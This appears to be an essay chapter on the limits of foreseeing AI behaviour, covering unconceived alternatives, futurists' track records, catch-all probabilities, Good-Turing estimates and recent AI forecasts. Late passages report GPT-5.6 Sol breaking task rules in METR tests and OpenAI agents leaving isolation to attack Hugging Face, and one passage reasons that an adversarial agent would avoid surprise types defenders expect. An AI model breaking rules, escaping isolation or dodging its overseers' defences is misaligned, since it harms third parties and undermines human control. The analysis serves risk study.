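Scientists can spend a whole career on a question, far longer than the three minutes Boggle players have, and their colleagues would gain by finding an answer they had missed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have still missed important answers.

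Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they have considered. This reasoning works only if they have considered the true theory, or something close to it. Stanford argues from history that they usually had not. Scientists repeatedly settled on a fundamental theory when the evidence supported another one equally well, but none of them had thought of it. Later scientists did, and accepted it. Stanford infers that today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

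One of his main examples is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin suggested that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same parts in the offspring. On this theory, the parent's features cause the child's. Darwin did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material, which is much closer to what biologists now believe. He had trouble with the idea even after Francis Galton proposed a theory of that kind in 1875. He wrote to Galton that the essay was extremely difficult to understand and that he could only guess at some of the points on which they differed.

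The main reply is that science has changed too much for its past failures to be a guide to current theories. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach argued in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011) that the amount of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years for centuries. If it doubles every 20 years, it doubles three times in 60 years, so work more than 60 years old makes up an eighth of the total. Most of the theories scientists have abandoned come from that early work, and the best current theories have survived nearly all the testing ever done.

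This is a good reason to trust well-tested results, such as the rule that chemical reactions leave atomic nuclei unchanged, but a weaker reason to think that scientists have thought of every theory worth considering. However many experiments agree with a theory, they also agree with any unknown rival that predicts the same results. Stanford adds that peer review and research grants may now discourage scientists from looking for radical alternatives.

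Stanford's examples show that a community of able people can search for decades and still be wrong to treat its list of alternatives as complete. They give no evidence of cognitive closure, because people eventually conceived every alternative in them, and Stanford could not have cited one that nobody had conceived.

### Clarke's two kinds of failure

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed the communications satellite, blamed some failed predictions on a failure of nerve, in which a forecaster has all the facts he needs but can't accept where they lead. His examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued at the start of the 20th century that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could produce a practical flying machine.

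Clarke's chapter "The Failure of Imagination" describes forecasters who reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for important facts that nobody has discovered yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn what the stars are made of, but by the 1860s scientists were identifying elements from the lines in starlight. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. He knew as much about nuclei as anyone, but nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938.

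Exploratory engineering calculates what the known facts imply, so it can correct a failure of nerve but not a failure of imagination, where the facts needed for the calculation are still missing.

Clarke also made two lists of inventions and discoveries. The table gives some items from each.

| Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|
| Cars, flying machines, submarines, spaceships | X-rays, nuclear energy |
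| Telephones, robots | Radio, television, photography, sound recording |
| Death rays, turning one element into another | Transistors, lasers, superconductors |
| Artificial life, immortality | Relativity, quantum mechanics |
| Invisibility, levitation, teleportation, telepathy | Finding what stars are made of, carbon dating |

Many of the expected items had been familiar ideas for centuries, although some did not exist when Clarke wrote and some may be impossible. Everything on the unexpected list was real, and he believed nobody had foreseen any of it long in advance.

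The lists suggest that people are good at naming things they already want to do, such as flying or living forever, but much worse at foreseeing an invention that depends on a phenomenon nobody has observed. But which list an item belongs on depends partly on how one describes it. No one before 1895 expected X-rays, though a doctor in any century could have wished to see inside a patient without cutting. Clarke counted photography as unexpected, yet a French novel of 1760, Tiphaigne de la Roche's *Giphantie*, describes a sticky canvas that keeps the image of whatever is in front of it, though it gives no workable method for making one.

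Even an expected invention can have unexpected results. According to The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, Clarke thought the car was easy to imagine because everyone could picture a carriage without a horse. The hard part was imagining the huge car parks and drive-through businesses that appeared once everybody had a car. In an essay on the future, Clarke warned that inventions already made or soon to come might change society more than any prophet could imagine.

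### Scoring the futurists

Famous mistakes show how forecasters fail but not how often. To find out how often, someone has to collect a forecaster's predictions and score them for accuracy.

In 2002, Richard Albright checked a list of a hundred technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967 and thought very likely by the end of the century. Judges considered about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in every other field.

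A forecaster's score can depend heavily on who marks the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil marked 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them (86%) correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and published the results in 2013. Of their 531 verdicts, 43% were "true" or "weakly true", 43% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Dan Luu, a programmer who marked a different selection in 2022, put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%. Markers have to decide, for example, whether a phone in a pocket is close enough to Kurzweil's prediction that computers would commonly be part of clothes and jewellery.

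Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, paid the research firm Arb to mark the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke. In 2022 he concluded that the record of futurists seemed "fine", a view that Epoch AI shares. Luu objected that many of the predictions marked correct were too vague or too easy to be worth much. Markers may also use a later edition of a book, in which the author has revised forecasts after seeing how events were turning out. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* came out in revised editions in 1973, 1982 and 1999, as Arsov (2025) notes in *Quotes*.

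Studies of futurists may also overstate how accurate futurists are, because researchers tend to study famous ones, who may be famous because some of their guesses came true. Books from 1962 whose guesses were equally reasonable but all wrong are probably out of print, which makes them less likely to be studied.

More seriously, a score covers only the predictions somebody made. Suppose a futurist predicts ten important inventions and eight of them appear, along with 92 others she didn't predict. She was right 80% of the time but foresaw only 8% of the important inventions. Albright's and Armstrong's scores are the first kind of percentage. Calculating the second kind would require a full list of important inventions, and people would disagree about what belongs on it. So even an excellent score would be weak evidence that a futurist could foresee most of what a superintelligence might do.

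### Leaving room for what is not on the list

A forecaster who knows that her list of possibilities is incomplete can add "something else" to it. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. In practice, people give it too little weight.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 1978) asked people to estimate how often different problems stop a car from starting. One group saw a diagram with six main causes, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, and a branch for all other problems. They attributed 39% of failures to three of the causes (the starter, the ignition and mischief) and another 8% to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without those three causes. This group should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. Car mechanics also gave too small a share to the missing causes.

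Even with a sensible figure for the catch-all, it is hard to learn from evidence. Take an invented example. An investigator thinks that plan A has a 50% chance of being what an AI is doing, plan B has 30%, and something she hasn't thought of has 20%. Then she observes an event that has a 10% chance of happening under plan A and a 2% chance under plan B. The new probability of plan A is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × *u*),

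where *u* is the chance of the event if the AI is doing something else. If *u* is 1%, plan A rises to 86%. If *u* is 50%, plan A falls to 32% and "something else" rises to 64%. But she has no way to calculate *u*, because "something else" doesn't say what the AI would do. The evidence does tell her that plan A is now about eight times as likely as plan B, since *u* has no effect on that comparison.

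A person who learns of a new possibility also needs a way to adjust the probabilities she gave the old ones. One proposal, which economists call reverse Bayesianism, is to shrink them all by the same proportion. If A had 60% and B had 40%, and C now gets 20%, then A falls to 48% and B to 32%, so A is still one and a half times as likely as B.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), a short book on reasoning about unknown possibilities, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this rule is sometimes wrong. For example, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He decides they are probably having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests they could be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he hadn't thought of. Because this gives an innocent reason for the visit, he should now think an affair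 less likely relative to friendship, but the rule would keep the ratio of their probabilities the same.

A new idea about what an AI is doing can also change how likely the old explanations seem. Suppose an engineer thinks that an AI's odd network traffic comes from either a fault or an attack. She favours an attack because she can't see how a fault would produce the traffic. If a colleague describes a harmless process that would produce it, she should reconsider the old explanations as well as add the new one. She might also raise the probability she gives to "something else", because she has just learned that her list was missing something important.

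Engineers often protect against dangers without estimating their probabilities. Dunning mentions that architects learn to calculate how much concrete a building needs and then use eight times as much. The same extra strength resists many unforeseen dangers, but it works less well against an agent that can look for a way in unrelated to the strength of the walls.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of surprise

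Past surprises can provide a better figure for the catch-all than a guess. While working on German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often something will turn up that is not yet in the records. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. If a record has *N* entries, and *n*₁ of them are of a kind that appears only once, the chance that the next entry will be of a new kind is about

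*n*₁ / *N*.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a laboratory has recorded 200 surprises from its AI systems, and 60 of them were of a kind seen only once. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is then about 60/200, or 30%.

To see why, suppose each of the 200 surprises in turn had arrived last. The 60 that are the only ones of their kind would each have been new, and the other 140 would have resembled an earlier surprise. So a surprise picked at random from the record and placed last would have been new 30% of the time. The next surprise should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same source.

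The method gives a probability without anyone having to describe the missing kinds, which Boggle players could not do either. But it does not estimate how many missing kinds there are or how much harm they could do. The result also depends on how the laboratory sorts its surprises. Later cases may join the evolved radio circuit if the laboratory files it under "unexpected use of the surroundings". Under a narrower label, such as "picks up signals from nearby computers", the circuit may remain the only case of its kind and raise the estimate.

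A single Boggle player can't use the method on her own list, because every word appears on it once. Two players can compare lists. Suppose each finds 30 words, and 10 are on both lists. The second player found a third of the first player's words. If she found the same share of all the words, there are about 90. Together the players have found 50, so about 40 are missing. But if neither player knows words like "knop", the real number is higher. Comparing human forecasters has the same weakness, since an idea that is hard for one person to think of is often hard for everyone.

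A more capable agent breaks the assumption that makes the 30% reliable, which is that future surprises come from the same source as past ones. Suppose that after the laboratory starts using a much more capable AI, half of its surprises come from the new system and half from the old ones. If a share *q* of the new system's surprises are of new kinds, the overall chance of a new kind is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × *q*.

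The chance is still 30% if *q* is 0.3, but 60% if *q* is 0.9. We can't tell from the old record which value is right, because the old systems produced only surprises that were within their abilities. Another 10,000 of their surprises would make the 30% more precise for the old systems but leave *q* unknown.

An agent trying to get past people's defences could make the record even less useful. People would prepare first for the kinds of surprise they had seen most often. An agent that knew this would have a reason to avoid those kinds, so the surprises most common in the record would become rare. The laboratory may also fail to record a method that it can't recognise even after the method has worked.

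The laboratory could start a new record for the new system. If nine of the first ten surprises were each the only one of their kind, the estimate would be 90%. But ten cases are too few for much confidence, and if the system was still improving, the tenth surprise would have come from a more capable system than the first.

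## How well people have anticipated actual AI systems

In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon told a conference that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He had made the prediction with Allen Newell, his collaborator on some of the first AI programs. A computer did reach that level, but only after 40 years, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Naming a future ability, predicting when it will arrive, and foreseeing abilities or behaviour that nobody has thought to list are three different tasks. Moitra was asking about the third.

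Most of the recent evidence is about how well people predict when AI systems will reach particular achievements. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and someone has to write the tasks before anyone can forecast a score on them. So a forecaster who correctly predicts next year's score has shown only that she can judge how fast AI systems are progressing towards an achievement other people have already described.

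### Forecasting scores

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

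The experts were too cautious, but perhaps by less than this result suggests. A reader pointed out in a comment below the post that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added two. Five out of 15 is consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%, and the low end is close to what the experts expected.

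The panel was also too cautious about METR's time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks and measures the length of each task by how long a skilled person takes. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes four times in five. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the longest horizon had covered about 84% of the rise that the experts expected by December. Anthropic had built the model before the survey began,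 so part of the panel's mistake was underestimating how far METR's chart lagged behind existing systems.

On 20 November METR published results from a new set of tasks, some much longer. Progress on tasks that a computer can check is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The median expert had expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, imply that extrapolating from general capability scores would already put OpenAI's models at about nine hours and Google's at about six. Naam doubts that much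 about real work can be inferred from these extrapolations, which are not measurements.

Longer-range forecasts have been too low as well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, but both groups also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

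People who follow AI closely both overestimate and underestimate its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results for 2025 with the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it.

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Security competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
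| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Many of these forecasters seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which it did. Many had argued, correctly, that a model was unlikely to devise a truly new threat, but the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with only basic training. Their median forecast was a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but nobody could score that forecast because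 OpenAI had stopped rating persuasion.

A run of errors in the same direction is more informative than one error. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster explains that models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better than he expected. He did not think this alone meant much, since some models are bound to be large improvements. But after he had seen those models, the next one exceeded his expectations too. If he had adjusted by the right amount, the next model should have been about as likely to fall short of his expectations as to exceed them.

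### Grading AI 2027

Forecasting a whole course of events is harder than forecasting a score. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company and then becomes superintelligent, all in 2027. The story was not exactly a prediction, because although *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave superhuman coding a substantial chance of arriving by 2027, Eli Lifland's own median date was 2030.

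The AI Futures Project has twice graded the predictions in its story *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story. The story had an AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. The group also acknowledged some misses, such as China merging its AI projects, which did not seem to have happened.

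The group's dates got later during 2025. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the story, moved his median date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, and was August 2028 as of 26 July 2026. A single system must pass several tests to qualify, including a version of the Turing test from a competition that has not run since 2019 and exploring every room of an old Atari game after limited practice. The date may have moved because forecasters doubted that anyone would build or test such a system, even though AI was improving.

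Predicted dates for human-level AI also depend heavily on how it is defined. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post, estimates that the typical expert prediction moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. But in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median of 2050 for an AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation.

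In November, *AI 2027* began to look more accurate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI 2027*, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. METR's figure includes every cause of faster progress, but if 80% of a doubling comes from AI, AI alone raises the speed to about 1.8 times.

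In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi considers this several months ahead of the story's schedule. He adds that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The figure also comes from easily checked tasks, so it may overstate the real improvement.

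Naam looks at work inside AI companies and reaches nearly the opposite verdict. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By this measure, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* forecast are more than 100 times too long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist might need only a tenth as long. Adjusting for this would still leave the forecast at least ten times too high. The rest of the gap probably arises because instructions in real work are vague and success is hard to define.

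The story correctly predicted that people would use AI to speed up AI research. But people don't agree on what would count as the arrival of that change, so the story's timing looks slightly early, somewhat late or wildly optimistic depending on what they measure.

### Judging a system as if it were a person

An AI system that solves olympiad problems may not be able to count, even though it is safe to assume that a person who solves them can. Human abilities tend to occur together because people have similar brains and similar schooling, whereas AI systems learn differently.

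OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents used in the company's own research succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved starting it. Someone who hired an engineer to monitor training would expect him to be able to start it too. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that take people two to four hours also rose from 23% to 46%. A user's opinion of the agents in March would have been wrong by October, though her opinion of a human colleague would probably still have been right.

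In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people how a model or a person had answered one question, and asked whether the same model or person would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 judgments across 79 kinds of task and found that people generalise in consistent ways, but that the models' abilities did not follow the pattern people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could therefore do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it.

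An invented example shows how this can happen. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so a user trusts it with only 20 questions, and it gets 19 right. A strong model impresses her, so she trusts it with 100, and it gets 85 right. If each right answer gains one point and each wrong answer loses ten, she scores 9 with the weak model and −65 with the strong one. If a wrong answer loses only one point, she does better with the strong model, scoring 70 instead of 18.

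The models in that study are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the problem remains because people also trust them with harder work.

People may predict an AI's abilities better by asking whether a computer can check the answer than by asking whether people find the task hard. Developers can train a model by rewarding it for correct answers, which is much easier in mathematics and coding than in choosing a research question. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models can also fail at tasks where a computer can check much of the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, although much of that code can be checked by computer.

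### Whether intelligence has a single scale

These uneven results are a problem for any argument about AI that is "more intelligent than people". The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale of intelligence exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary.

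Suppose a system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in household repairs, while a person scores 40 and 80. If the overall score is a weighted average of the two, the system is ahead when mathematics has more than half the weight and behind when it has less. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that no choice of weights is the correct one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". In one of their examples, a change too small for people to see can make a program that labels photographs give a ridiculous label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people don't notice, although some critics took the mistakes as proof that the programs had learned nothing real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a silly mistake doesn't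 show that a system is unintelligent overall, just as optical illusions don't show that people are. For the same reason, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system is good at anything else.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, had made a bolder version of this argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He points out that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.

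Kelly's conclusion is too strong, because some comparisons have the same result on every scale. If the system in the example improves to 95 in mathematics and 85 in repairs, its overall score is higher than the person's whatever *w* is. People also know that an adult is better at solving problems than a toddler, even though nobody has a formula for it. A superintelligence would greatly outperform the best people across many general domains, so it would score higher than them unless the scale gave most of the weight to the things it did badly. Kelly's point about trade-offs doesn't prevent this, because the superintelligence only has to outperform people, even if a specialised program might still beat it at chess.

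AI abilities are also partly related to one another. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on the five benchmarks in its survey are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. But all five are tests that people wrote for computers, and most involve coding, so the correlation is weak evidence about abilities such as household repair.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right that forecasters should not expect AI to acquire abilities in the same order as a child. They think systems that are far better than people at many things but worse at some are much more likely than systems that are better at everything. That would complicate Romero's argument but not refute it, since one can apply the argument to a single field at a time.

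### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers can sometimes forecast more exactly by training small models first. What they predict best is a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss usually falls with the amount of computing *C* used in training, roughly as

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that developers estimate from the small models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted that model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

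The loss doesn't directly measure what a model will be able to do. Suppose a problem has 30 steps, and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about 4% of such problems. At 95% it will solve 21%, and at 99% it will solve 74%. Someone who scores only the final answers will see an ability appear suddenly, even though the model has been improving steadily. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from this kind of scoring.

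In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict such jumps. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They used the size of that shift to estimate where the jump would come without the extra training. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing would be able to do the task. A fourfold increase was about a year's growth in the computing used for the largest models in the early 2020s.

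Newer work suggests that this kind of success is not typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reviewed existing data and found that task performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different data, could change the trend completely.

All these methods need a task with a score. People can use them to help predict when AI will gain an ability that someone has already named, but not to foresee an ability for which nobody has written a test.

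### What nobody had listed

The AI Futures Project made no predictions in *AI 2027* for most of the benchmarks it now considers important, because they did not exist when it wrote the story. The group's grades, like the scores given to earlier futurists, therefore cover only what somebody thought to predict.

Even a finished system can have abilities that its makers don't know about. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the words "Let's think step by step." People had expected AI to learn to do arithmetic, but anyone who tested this model without those words would have concluded that it was bad at arithmetic.

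Unexpected behaviour can also make it hard to judge a forecast about something people did anticipate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model breaking the rules of the tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts, so whether a forecast of it was right might depend on that choice too.

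In the most serious recent case, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, as METR reported in August. People had not anticipated this well enough, but that doesn't show that the agents were more intelligent than people. The general danger had been described long before, as in Arbital's example of a game-playing program that gets onto the internet, and an attack on the wrong target was a foreseeable failure in a hacking test. As with the evolved radio circuits, the attack was surprising partly because of what people had assumed about the test.

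OpenAI says its shift of research effort towards safety sped up significantly after the incident. That is a reasonable response to a danger people could have listed and prepared for. The attack would have been much better evidence of abilities beyond human understanding if security experts had studied the agents' records and still failed to work out why it succeeded.
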